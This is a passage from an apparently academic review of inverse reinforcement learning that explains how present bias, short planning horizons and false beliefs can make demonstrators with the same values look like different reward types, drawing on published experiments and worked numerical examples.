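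Two sophisticated people with the same reward and discounting can also behave differently at an early decision because they would break a later tie differently. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the second of two decisions is between 1 at once and 2 a step later, which count equally under these weights. At the first decision, those options count as 1/2 and 2/3. If the first decision also offers an immediate 1/2, someone who expects to wait for the 2 will strictly prefer to go on, while someone who expects to take the 1 will be indifferent.

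Skalse and Abate then add noise and ask which rewards produce the same behaviour. For the naive and sophisticated models, two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by a version of potential shaping adapted to the person's own weights. This version has no simple formula, but an analyst can compute it by working backwards from the last step. The resolute model still lacks an exact description, because a resolute person's choice in a given state can depend on how much time has passed.

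A further theorem is about what someone would do without the bias, if they discounted exponentially. In almost any environment where actions affect the next state, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the observed person but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The theorem's only exception is an exponential discounter who gives the next step the same weight as the observed person does.

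For instance, suppose someone with β = 0.5 and γ = 1 accepts an offer when refusing is worth 0. The offer might bring nothing now and 1 at the next step, or 2 now and a loss of 3 at the next step. Both are worth 0.5 to this person, so they would accept either with the same probability. Without the bias, the first offer would be worth 1 and the second −1. So even an analyst who knows β exactly can't tell from these acceptances whether the person would accept the offer without the bias.

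Seeing the person commit a step in advance would help, because from that distance the first offer is worth 0.5 and the second is worth −0.5. But Skalse and Abate's proof places the ambiguity immediately after the first choice that matters, where there is no earlier choice to observe. Like their theorem on discount factors, the proof allows any reward, so knowing roughly the reward from an offer could rule out the troublesome counterpart.

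This ambiguity can create a spurious pair even when the analyst gives every cluster the right β. If a present-biased cluster and an unbiased one both received the first offer, the method might still infer the second offer for the present-biased cluster and the first for the unbiased one. The analyst should therefore check whether a single reward fits both clusters, and not just compare the two rewards that the method returned. Skalse and Abate leave the case of a wrongly assumed discount function to future work, so they do not say how far an inferred reward can be from the truth when the analyst ignores present bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that choices usually identify β but rarely allow a precise estimate of it.

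### A present bias that nobody has

Adding β to the model also carries a risk, because a group can look present-biased when none of its members is. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple who discount exponentially, one with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.8, and who choose the option with the larger sum of their discounted utilities. If they can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, the sums are 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options move back a day, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they wait for the 15.

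The impatient partner's weight on the future shrinks faster, so the patient partner has more influence on choices about later dates. Jackson and Yariv prove that the same thing happens in any group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' discounted utilities, if the members share a utility function and at least two with positive weight have different discount factors. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve with k = 1.

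Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, found a similar effect in a survey of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate for public projects. Each economist gave a constant rate, but the rates varied so widely that the effective rate for society fell substantially over time. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) gives the same explanation, that people with high rates place almost no weight on the distant future and so have little effect on the rate society applies to it.

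Jackson and Yariv warn that econometricians who fit one set of preferences to a mixed population may wrongly conclude that people are present-biased. Whether this happens in a record of separate choices depends on the noise. If the two partners chose separately and without noise, the impatient one would always take the 10 and the patient one would always wait, so together they would choose the later reward half the time, however far off both rewards were. With noisy choices (λ = 2), they choose the later reward 47.7% of the time when the earlier one is immediate, and 51.9% of the time when both are a day further off. An analyst who put them in one cluster and fitted a single β and γ would match both percentages exactly with β = 0.96 and γ = 0.68.

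Comparing each person's near and distant choices avoids this error, since neither partner's preference reverses. This comparison is impossible when the recorded demonstrator is a group, such as a household with one bank account. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, subjects chose payments on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

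### How strong present bias is

The best evidence on the size of the bias comes from experiments that ask people to trade earlier rewards against later ones. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.938 for money, with a 95% interval from 0.905 to 0.972. For other rewards the average was 0.750, with an interval from 0.643 to 0.857. People showed the least bias about money, more about effort, and the most about rewards they consume, such as food.

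The gap may arise partly because people do not have to spend a payment when they receive it. Ramsey's point about small sums therefore applies, and choices about money may be weak evidence of how someone weighs pleasure now against pleasure later.

Estimates also differ a great deal between studies. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used a popular method in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. They found that the type of reward explained the most variation, though its effect weakened once they corrected for a modest tendency to publish results that show present bias. In studies with money, the estimates also depended on how soon people received the "immediate" payment.

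The risk of spurious types differs greatly between these averages. With γ = 1, a person's preference reverses only if the later reward is larger than the earlier one by a factor of less than 1/β, which means up to 33% larger at β = 0.75 but only up to about 7% larger at β = 0.938. Even without a reversal, a steady difference in choice frequencies can split a pool. Suppose half of a large pool has no bias, the other half has the average β, and everyone repeatedly chooses between 1 now and 1.5 a step later with λ = 0.2. By the same calculation as for the fork, an analyst who ignores the bias will find two types after about 12 choices per person if β is 0.75, and after about 300 if it is 0.938. Records of eating, exercise or work are therefore much more likely than financial records to produce spurious types.

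Differences between individuals matter more for clustering than the average does, and they seem to be real. Cheung, Tymula and Wang also tested 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found strong present bias for both money and food. The students' measured time preferences predicted their drinking and academic performance. But a student's bias for money was only moderately correlated with their bias for food. An analyst who measures β with questions about money and uses it to correct a record of what people eat will still have the wrong β for many of those people.

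## Short-sighted and limited planning

A discount factor, with or without present bias, describes how much weight people give to later rewards they have considered. However patient people are, they give no weight to rewards they never consider.

At the earlier fork, with a goal worth 1 one step away and a goal worth 2 five steps away, suppose a demonstrator has γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.2 and values both goals as everyone else does, but looks only three steps ahead. Like the four-step planner mentioned there, she takes the far path about 1% of the time, and an analyst who assumes full planning infers that the far goal is worth nothing to her. If ten people plan like this and ten others plan fully, the calculation used earlier for the fork favours two reward types after only two choices per person. (The calculations with the fork in this section are illustrative.)

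### Patience, depth and noise

Three different parameters can make someone pass up the far goal:

- Discounting: a reward R that is d steps away counts as γ^d × R.
- Planning depth: to someone who looks h steps ahead, that reward counts as γ^d × R if d is at most h, and as 0 otherwise.
- Temperature: the values stay the same, but the odds of choosing action a over action b are exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

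In a general environment, a planner with depth h works out action values from

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h−1}(s′)

starting from Q_0(s, a) = r(s, a). Here V_{h−1}(s′) is the value of the best action in s′ to someone who looks one step less far. At h = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Setting γ = 0 has the same effect, so depth and discounting coincide at that extreme.

Noise, impatience and limited planning depth otherwise affect choices differently. Noise alone can't make a patient full planner avoid the far goal, because raising λ only moves her rate of choosing it from 95% towards an even split. Impatience can reverse the preference, but because it also shrinks the value of the near goal, no discount factor brings the far goal's share below about 9.5% at λ = 0.2. Planning depth changes choices abruptly. Someone who looks four steps ahead takes the far path 1% of the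 time, while someone who looks five steps ahead takes it 95% of the time. A mixture model would therefore put these two people in different types, although their planning differs by only one step.

### Telling a short planner from an impatient one

Choices at a single fork can't identify the cause, because impatience combined with a low temperature can look like short planning. Someone who plans fully with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.092 also takes the far path about 1% of the time. Changing the far goal distinguishes these two explanations.

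| Far goal | Looks three steps ahead (γ = 0.95, λ = 0.2) | Plans fully (γ = 0.5, λ = 0.092) |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 2, five steps away | 1% | 1% |
| Worth 20, five steps away | 1% | 80% |
| Worth 2, three steps away | 98% | 6% |

A large enough prize will tempt the impatient person, but the short planner ignores any prize more than three steps away, however large. Once the goal is three steps away, she goes for it almost every time. The analyst who decided that the goal was worth nothing to her would still predict only a 1% chance that she goes for it.

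A planner who looks three steps ahead and replans at every step behaves exactly like a naive planner whose discount weights drop to zero after the third step. The choices in the table can therefore rule out constant discounting, but we can't tell from them whether she didn't consider the later steps or considered them and gave them no weight. A signpost to the far goal could help distinguish the two, like the reminder to the short-sighted clinician.

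Another test keeps the distance fixed and varies how hard the route is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find. A discount factor or a temperature applied to the true values cannot explain the switch, because those values are the same in both cases.

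Limited planning also affects which rewards an analyst can treat as equivalent. Suppose the far path gives an extra 2 at the third step and subtracts 2/0.95, or about 2.11, at the fourth. For a full planner with γ = 0.95, the two changes cancel. The three-step planner counts only the gain, so she now takes the far path 98% of the time instead of 1%. The earlier advice to ignore differences due to potential shaping therefore fails for her, because the shaping terms cancel only if she plans far enough ahead to include them all.

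Real people who plan only a few steps ahead may still give some value to what lies beyond their horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites experiments by Huys and colleagues (2012), in which models with a truncated search explained people's choices better than a model with a full horizon. It also draws on a model by Keramati and colleagues (2016), in which people plan a few steps and then rely on values learned from past outcomes. If the three-step planner has learned to value the third cell of the far path at 1, when it is worth about 1.8, she will take that path 39% of the time and seem to value the far goal at 1.11. Two people with the same rewards and planning depth could then end up in different reward types because one had more experience of the path.

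The 2026 paper assumes one shared reward rather than a mixture of rewards. It lets the mix of planning depths vary from state to state, because the same person may look further ahead in some situations than in others.

Limited planning can cause a visible misfit, as it did in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). The simulated driver had limited attention for obstacles, and fitting an extra reward on top of the true one could not capture its behaviour. Given the rationalisation formula, the misfit must have come from limits on the form of the extra reward, or from behaviour that depended on more than the recorded state.

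### One game, three ways of playing it

The best human evidence comes from an experiment that gave everyone the same payoffs. In *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004) gave subjects a problem too hard to solve exactly and used a Bayesian classifier to infer how many different decision rules the group used. The design and figures below come from their 2002 working paper.

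The subjects, 139 students at the University of Arizona, chose between two options in each of 15 rounds. Option 2 paid 4,000 points plus a random amount between −5,000 and 5,000. Option 1 paid 3,000 plus a similar random amount, and switching to it from option 2 cost 5,000 points. Option 1 also paid a bonus of 7,500 once a subject had chosen it six times, and the bonus lasted for four more choices of option 1. No payoff could fall below zero. Subjects knew these rules and saw both current payoffs before choosing. Ten thousand points were worth a dollar.

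Option 1 is therefore an investment, and the hard part is deciding how much current income to give up for it. In round 1, the best rule is to take option 2 only if it gives at least 3,733 points more. This threshold changes with the round and with earlier choices. A player who has chosen option 1 only once before round 7 needs to choose it in all nine remaining rounds to collect the full bonus, and the threshold rises to 10,070. A player who always took the larger current payoff would earn about 25% less than an optimal one.

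The classifier took the current payoffs as given. It described each type by an amount of random error and a flexible formula in which each option's future value depended on how often the subject had chosen each option. Houser and colleagues fitted models with one to four types and compared their marginal likelihoods, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The three-type model was clearly the best, with a log marginal likelihood of −1,224, compared with −1,312 for the best four-type model and −1,364 for the best two-type model. For 86% of subjects, the most likely type had a probability of at least 90%.

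| | Near Rational | Fatalist | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 51 (37%) | 55 (40%) | 33 (24%) |
| Mean earnings in the paid game | $8.80 | $8.08 | $7.60 |
| Loss relative to optimal play | 2.3% | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| Collected the whole bonus | 94% | 69% | 36% |
| Size of random error (points) | 209 | 864 | 2,271 |
| Mean practice games | 58 | 69 | 75 |

All three types took the future into account in round 1. They demanded roughly the right premium, between about 3,500 and 4,300 points, while a player who ignored the future would have demanded none. Fatalists who had not chosen option 1 much by round 5 then lowered the premium when they should have raised it, as if they had given up on the bonus. Confused subjects lowered the premium too fast after a few choices of option 1 and became more short-sighted as the game went on. One of them described a strategy of pressing 1 "several times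 in the first 10 periods" and then taking the bigger payoff. No subject, not even a Near Rational one, ever took option 2 during the bonus phase, although doing so can be worthwhile because it saves a bonus round for a better draw.

A single planning depth would describe these people poorly. It could represent someone who ignored the bonus from the start, but not someone who invested correctly at first and then gave up.

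Subjects could practise as much as they liked over two days before playing once for money. In the 2004 article, Houser and colleagues report that the types who did best in practice also tended to do best for money, but that the agreement was far from perfect. They attribute the differences to classification errors and to subjects who changed type as they learned or tried harder. A person's type in this game therefore partly reflects how much they have learned, and an analyst who pooled practice and paid games could assign the same person to two types.

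### What a reward mixture would have made of the same data

Houser and colleagues could interpret their types as ways of planning because the experimenters set the payoffs and paid subjects all the money at the end of the session, so subjects had no reason to discount later rounds. A mixture over rewards would instead assume that everyone plans optimally and that people value the payoffs differently.

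Suppose a subject in round 7 has chosen option 1 once and would switch to option 2 for a premium of 4,000 points instead of the optimal 10,070, but plays optimally from then on. A model that assumes full planning can fit this choice only if she dislikes option 1 by 6,070 points, or about 61 cents, at that moment. A reward mixture with one fixed value for each option or for the bonus would probably show Fatalists caring less about the bonus than Near Rational subjects did. Confused subjects made random errors about eleven times as large as those of Near Rational subjects, so a model with one temperature for everyone would also tend to scale down their rewards, as if money mattered less to them. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on the data.

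The same misreading could happen outside the laboratory. The game resembles choosing an occupation, where option 1 is like schooling or white-collar work that pays off only after enough experience. Houser and colleagues point out that econometric models of such choices attribute all differences between people to preferences or constraints, because they assume that everyone forecasts and plans correctly. For instance, Keane and Wolpin's 1997 model of young men's careers allows for differences in skills and in tastes for leisure and school. In such career data, a Fatalist would probably look like someone who disliked school.

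One could object that the subjects didn't all value the same things, even with equal payments in the laboratory. Some may have wanted to finish quickly, and others may have disliked risk. Playing well earned only a few dollars more than ignoring the future, so a modest dislike of effort could have outweighed the gain.

The practice records count against the effort explanation. Confused subjects practised the most and Near Rational subjects the least, whereas one would expect the reverse if the Confused were just in a hurry. Risk is harder to exclude. Houser and colleagues ignored it when calculating optimal play because the stakes were small, and they acknowledge that their flexible formula would absorb any departure from risk neutrality. Their method therefore counts a difference in values as a difference in planning, while a reward mixture does the reverse. Still, someone who avoided option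 1 out of caution should have undervalued it in round 1, when the bonus was furthest away, and none of the types did so by much. Planning seems the better explanation for most of the differences, though some individuals may have had other reasons.

### Inferring how long someone thinks

Jacob and colleagues estimate limited planning directly, by treating the amount of computation behind each choice as an unknown. They call it an inference budget. In their model, person or group i draws a budget b for each decision from its own distribution p_i, runs a planning procedure for that long, and acts on the result. The probability of an observed action is

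P(a | s) = Σ p_i(b) π(a | s; R, b)

where the sum runs over the possible budgets and R is the reward. The analyst chooses the reward and the budget distributions together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, subject to a prior.

Trying every budget would normally be slow. The method relies on planning procedures that build each step on the previous one and can return an answer at any point, so one run up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

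Jacob and colleagues tested the method in three domains. The first was a simulated maze with five exits of different value and five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model, which explains poor choices by noise alone, predicted 20% and did not distinguish the agents, inferring much the same noise level for all five. The size of the gap between 44% and 20% is hard to interpret, however, because guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time.

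They attribute the new model's remaining errors entirely to the inferred values of the exits, although some errors would have occurred anyway because the simulated agents chose partly at random. If they are right about the cause, the result is discouraging for anyone sorting people by their values. The method learned how far each agent planned but still inferred the wrong values for the exits, even in the ideal case where the agents followed the model that the analyst fitted.

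The second domain was a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. Across 46,994 rounds of human play, the budget model had no real advantage in prediction over a noise model. It scored 84.0% against 83.9% when both models grouped players by skill, and 82.7% against 83.5% when both grouped rounds by difficulty. The inferred budgets did make sense, since the weakest players seemed to use words literally while stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener.

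In chess, the third domain, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. When players were grouped by rating, the method predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for an alternative that varied how the search explores moves and 42.06% for imitation without search. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. That pattern is better evidence than the small gain in accuracy, because the time limit is a known constraint on thinking and is unrelated to how much a player wants to win.

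The interpretation of the chess results also depends on players sharing a goal. Jacob and colleagues assume that all players want to win, and learn one measure of a position's value for everyone before fitting the budgets. If some players preferred exciting positions or quick draws, those preferences could look like shallow thinking in the model. None of the three tests mixed people who had different goals with people who had different budgets.

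### Fitting values and planning together

Researchers can deliberately vary the values a language model is meant to have. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told three models what to care about, using 24 profiles that gave different priority to the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The models then played three social dilemmas, games where individual and group interests conflict. They contributed to a public good, paid to prevent a collective loss, or harvested a shared resource. Each game lasted one to five rounds, against a partner who followed a disclosed rule.

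Abels and colleagues fitted the preference weights together with separate parameters for discounting, planning and noise. With eleven possible actions, the choice rule is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s)] + ε/11

Here p_full comes from planning over all remaining rounds with a fitted discount factor, and p_one from considering only the current round. Both also include a fitted temperature and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last action. The parameter ω is the probability of one-step planning, and ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the player picks at random. A constant discount factor describes a player who always gives the future the same reduced weight, whereas ω allows for one who sometimes ignores it.

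The joint model predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than a model that fixed the preferences at their instructed values and refitted only the other parameters. The gain was statistically significant in every game on all six measures, including the share of choices predicted correctly and the probability given to the actual choice, but Abels and colleagues report no single overall figure for it. The joint model also did better on most measures than a model that fitted the preferences but assumed full planning and almost no noise. This second comparison is closer to the problem of spurious types, but it removes discounting, short planning and noise together, so it doesn't show how much short planning contributed.

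A model can predict choices better without correctly separating values from planning, and Abels and colleagues say that joint fitting does not guarantee a unique separation. A low contribution could come from indifference to the partner, from impatience or from one-step planning. When the choices don't distinguish between these explanations, the prior has a large influence. Their prior favours full planning, with an average of 0.2 for ω and 0.8 for the discount factor, so the fitted model will tend to explain ambiguous short-sighted choices as preferences.

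The inferred values also varied across games. Players told to care only about the environment received an average environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. An analyst who clustered these weights could sort players with the same instructions into two reward types. The lower weight may reflect planning errors that the inference model failed to capture, since choices in the shared-resource game change the stock available in later rounds. The players may also have applied the instructions differently in that game, or their priorities may have been harder to infer from their choices.

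The last round of a game helps to separate preferences from poor planning, because there is nothing left to plan for. Without instructions about values, the three language models seemed to weigh their own and a partner's payoff about equally in simple one-off choices, but to give weight almost only to their own in the dilemmas. Abels and colleagues found that this mismatch persisted in final rounds, so poor planning cannot be the whole explanation. The same check would work for the game that Houser and colleagues designed. In round 15, the last round, a subject who disliked option 1 would sometimes turn it down even when it paid more, whereas a Fatalist without that dislike would have no reason to.

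## False beliefs about the world

Someone who plans carefully and far ahead will still choose badly if she is wrong about what her actions do. Suppose a demonstrator at the fork believes that the route to the far goal succeeds with probability 0.3, when in fact it always succeeds. She has γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.2, and values the far goal at 2 like everyone else. To her the far path is worth 0.3 × 0.95⁵ × 2 = 0.46, compared with 0.95 for the near one, so she takes it only 8% of the time. An analyst who plans with the true probability can match this only by valuing the far goal at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If ten people share her belief and ten others know the truth, the calculation used earlier for the fork favours two reward types after two choices each. (The calculations in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.)

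The same substitution works in any environment. Let P̂ be the transition probabilities she believes in, P the true ones, and V the continuation values she computes from her beliefs. The analyst needs a reward r′ that gives the same action values under P, so

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

The inferred reward for an action is too high by any future value she wrongly expects from it and too low by any she fails to expect. Overconfidence therefore inflates it. If the route worked only 30% of the time but she was sure it would work, an analyst who knew the true rate would infer a value of 2/0.3, or about 6.7.

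This reward reproduces her choices exactly. But unlike the correction for a wrong discount factor, it can't always be replaced by a reward that depends only on the state reached. Suppose two doors lead to the same room and she believes that only the left one does. She will nearly always go left, while a reward for reaching the room predicts that she will use both doors equally often. The analyst could notice this mismatch. But if the method also allows rewards for actions, it will infer that she likes the left door.

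### Wrong about the state, or wrong about what actions do

In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent sets out for noodles without knowing that the shop is closed, which is a false belief about the current state. The demonstrator at the fork could make the same kind of mistake by thinking there is a 70% chance that a gate on the far path is shut today. Or she might have a false belief about transitions, thinking that each of the five steps succeeds only 79% of the time, which also gives the whole route about a 30% chance of success.

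Both beliefs lead her to take the far path 8% of the time, but her behaviour would differ in other settings. If the far goal moves to two steps away, behind the same gate, under the first belief she still expects a 30% chance of success and takes the path 11% of the time. Under the second, she expects a 62% chance and takes it 70% of the time. Seeing the gate open would immediately correct the first belief but not the second. If she expected the same failures on every path, including the near one, she would behave exactly like someone with γ = 0.75.

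*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes how to infer an agent's goal together with its history of beliefs about the state. The probability of each action depends on what the agent believed at the time, which may differ from the true state. But the calculation assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, so only the observer is uncertain. This assumption makes inference much easier but rules out false beliefs.

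### When experience corrects the belief

Suppose the demonstrator starts with the belief she would have after seeing three successes in ten trips, and updates it after each trip of her own. After n successful trips, she estimates the chance of success as (3 + n)/(10 + n).

| Successful trips | Believed chance of success | Takes the far path | Value the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 8% | 0.60 |
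| 4 | 0.50 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 53% | 1.26 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 74% | 1.50 |

A method that clusters trajectories may assign her early trajectories to a type that prefers the near goal and her later ones to a type that prefers the far goal. Her values would seem to have changed, when she had only learned that the route works.

She learns about the far path only by taking it, and she avoids it. If she never explores on purpose, she needs about 43 choices on average to complete nine trips. With λ = 0.1 she needs about 230, because she seldom takes the far path by accident. People who act more consistently on a false belief keep it longer, which makes the spurious type look more stable. An analyst could check whether her choices shift after successful trips, but a taste that grows with exposure would produce the same pattern. Telling her the true success rate would be a better test, because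 her choices should change immediately if her belief is the cause.

### Why a small error about transitions carries no guarantee

The 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate that covers wrong discount factors also has a theorem on wrong transition probabilities. The theorem depends on redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average.

For example, a person can stay put, which is worth 0, or take a gamble that leads to state A or state B and ends the run. She believes each state has a probability of 0.5. One possible reward function gives 1 for reaching either state. Another gives 101 for reaching A and −99 for reaching B. Both make the gamble worth 1 on average, so she behaves the same way under either.

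Now suppose A's true probability is 0.49. The gamble is still worth 1 under the first reward, but under the second it is worth 0.49 × 101 − 0.51 × 99 = −1, so staying put is better. An analyst who knows the true probabilities sees the same behaviour in both cases and must infer the same reward for both, so the best action under that reward will be wrong in one of them. A smaller error in her belief has the same effect if the amounts are larger.

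The theorem covers any behavioural model whose choices do not respond to redistribution. If the analyst and the demonstrator use different transition probabilities, no such model can guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds whether the analyst, the demonstrator, or neither is right. The longer article by Skalse and Abate extends the result to arbitrarily small errors, showing that no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the two rewards is possible. The result applies to all the standard models and to any policy computed from optimal action values. Skalse and Abate found it less surprising than the result about discounting.

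Letting rewards depend only on the current state and action eliminates redistribution, but does not help much. Suppose the gamble itself gives a reward of 1, and the person then collects 100 for being in A or −100 for being in B before the run ends. The later rewards cancel on average at even odds, but not if the probability of A is 0.49. Ruling out very large rewards would be more useful.

As with discounting, how much false beliefs affect clustering depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose one person thinks state A has probability 0.50 and another thinks it has probability 0.49. At λ = 0.2, both take a gamble 99% of the time if it pays 1 in either state. If it pays 101 in A and −99 in the other state, the first person takes it 99% of the time and the second 1%. Small differences in belief are therefore most likely to create spurious types when large gains and losses nearly balance, as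 they might in a decision about risky surgery.

### Learning what people believe from tasks with known rewards

Choices contain too little information to determine both beliefs and rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026) make this point in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by counting unknowns. With three states and two actions, the choice probabilities supply three independent numbers. Even if the analyst fixes the reward of one action in each state, three rewards, twelve transition probabilities and a discount factor remain unknown.

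Economists usually close this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and when people's beliefs are false, it leads economists to infer a false reward. The alternative is to study cases where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who plausibly value winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can then use the players' choices of serve direction to infer how they think each serve affects their chance of winning.

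*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) introduced an early general method based on the same idea. The method first uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to fit a transition model under which those actions would have been close to optimal. It then uses that model in place of the true one to infer rewards in new tasks.

One training task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs about the world. If she is heading for a single target, anything she does is consistent with believing that every action leads straight to it. Several tasks with different targets rule this belief out, because the same beliefs have to explain her actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed outcomes of an action to those that some available action could really produce, which helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

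In a 2018 experiment on a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs, while the two-step method recovered them accurately. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, still leaves joint inference of rewards and internal beliefs to future work.

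Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the fitted model had a slower game speed than the real game. The researchers used this model to replace each player's input with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

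The improvement shows that the fitted model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed it. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. They also assume that beliefs stay fixed, which is more plausible for experienced users than for the learner at the fork. They inferred rewards only for simulated users, so the study does not show that the method recovers people's values.

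### Choosing between recorded outcomes

A demonstrator chooses an action before seeing where it leads, so her beliefs affect every choice. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) instead study data from people who watch two short recordings of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The recordings show what each action did, so beliefs matter only for what the person imagines will happen afterwards.

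The bootstrapped-return model scores a recording by the sum of its rewards plus V(s_T), the person's own estimate of the future value of the final state s_T. An analyst fits the reward function r and V together. For example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so she prefers a recording that moves left. An analyst who assumes she knows the true layout infers a large reward on the left. With the bootstrapped model, the analyst can attribute her choice to V and leave the reward at the treasure.

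Marklund and Van Roy prove that goals and beliefs come apart in this way under two conditions:

- some reward function describes the person's preferences over complete futures;
- she prefers one recording to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it, and she imagines all these futures using one fixed policy and one fixed set of transition probabilities.

The policy and the probabilities can be wrong, as long as the long-run share of time spent in each state of the imagined future does not depend on where the recording ends. This requirement is violated if a person thinks that some recordings end in one inescapable trap and others in a different one, or if her beliefs change as she watches.

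In one test, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons for each person to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster with pairs of recordings that ended in the same state, because the two future values cancel.

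This would help at the fork. If the demonstrator watches a recording that reaches the far goal and one that reaches the near goal, and both end in the same place, her doubts about the route no longer matter. She should prefer the recording with the goal worth 2. But the model does not discount rewards within a recording, so impatience could still look like a difference in values. Analysts also have to collect these comparisons, since a record of ordinary behaviour does not contain them.

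### People who draw different conclusions from the same information

People given the same information can still form different beliefs. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) showed 193 students two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with known mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer picked X or Y with stated odds, picked a cart by a coin flip, and drew a ball from the chosen urn. The students saw the ball and reported the probability that it came from an urn labelled X.

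In one problem, 70% of the balls in cart A's urn X and 25% in its urn Y were purple. In cart B, the figures were 35% and 85%. If X and Y are equally likely and the ball is purple, weighing both carts correctly gives a probability of 0.49 that it came from urn X. Someone who assumes the ball came from cart B, because purple is more common there, will say 0.29.

Qiao used a mixture model to sort the students by their reports in 27 such problems. The model classified 132 as Bayesian (they weighed both carts), 33 as best-fit (they relied on the more likely cart), and 28 as non-movers (they kept to the initial odds). For 167 students, the assigned type had a probability above 90%.

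An analyst could easily mistake these belief types for reward types. Suppose the students could bet on X in this problem. An analyst who assumed that everyone was Bayesian would conclude that a best-fit student valued the prize at only 60% of what it was worth to her (0.29/0.49). In another problem, the best-fit answer after a purple ball is 0.71 and the Bayesian answer is 0.51, so the same student would seem to value the prize 38% more than she does. A method that clustered bets could assign her to two reward types.

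The evidence that belief types exist is stronger than the evidence for how many there are. Qiao chose the three types in advance, and when each type could have its own level of error in the model, the number of best-fit students rose from 33 to 63. Many of the extra students may have been noisy Bayesians. Still, the best-fit students' reports often matched the answer for a single cart, while the Bayesians' reports usually fell between the single-cart answers, which suggests that the two groups reasoned differently.

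The experiment also shows that values can influence beliefs. In a second set of problems, students received 25 tokens if the urn was X and 5 if it was Y, whatever they reported. This raised the best-fit students' reported probability of X by 8.4 percentage points on average, but the Bayesians' by only 0.5, which could be chance. If wanting the far goal made someone at the fork raise her estimate of success from 0.50 to 0.584, an analyst who assumed certain success would infer a value of 1.17 instead of 1.00. An analyst who measured her beliefs, using the approach of the bed net study in the next section, would infer 2 in both cases, but her beliefs would still depend partly on what she wanted.

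## Whether choices can tell discounting from values

Without further assumptions, no amount of choice data can show whether two reward types differ only in patience. Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the discount factor γ in what economists call dynamic discrete choice models, where people choose, with some randomness, among a few actions at each step. Magnac and Thesmar made the result more exact in 2002 by showing that, for any value of γ, once the analyst fixes γ and the reward for one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. The theorem of Cao and colleagues, proved two decades later, is much the same result.

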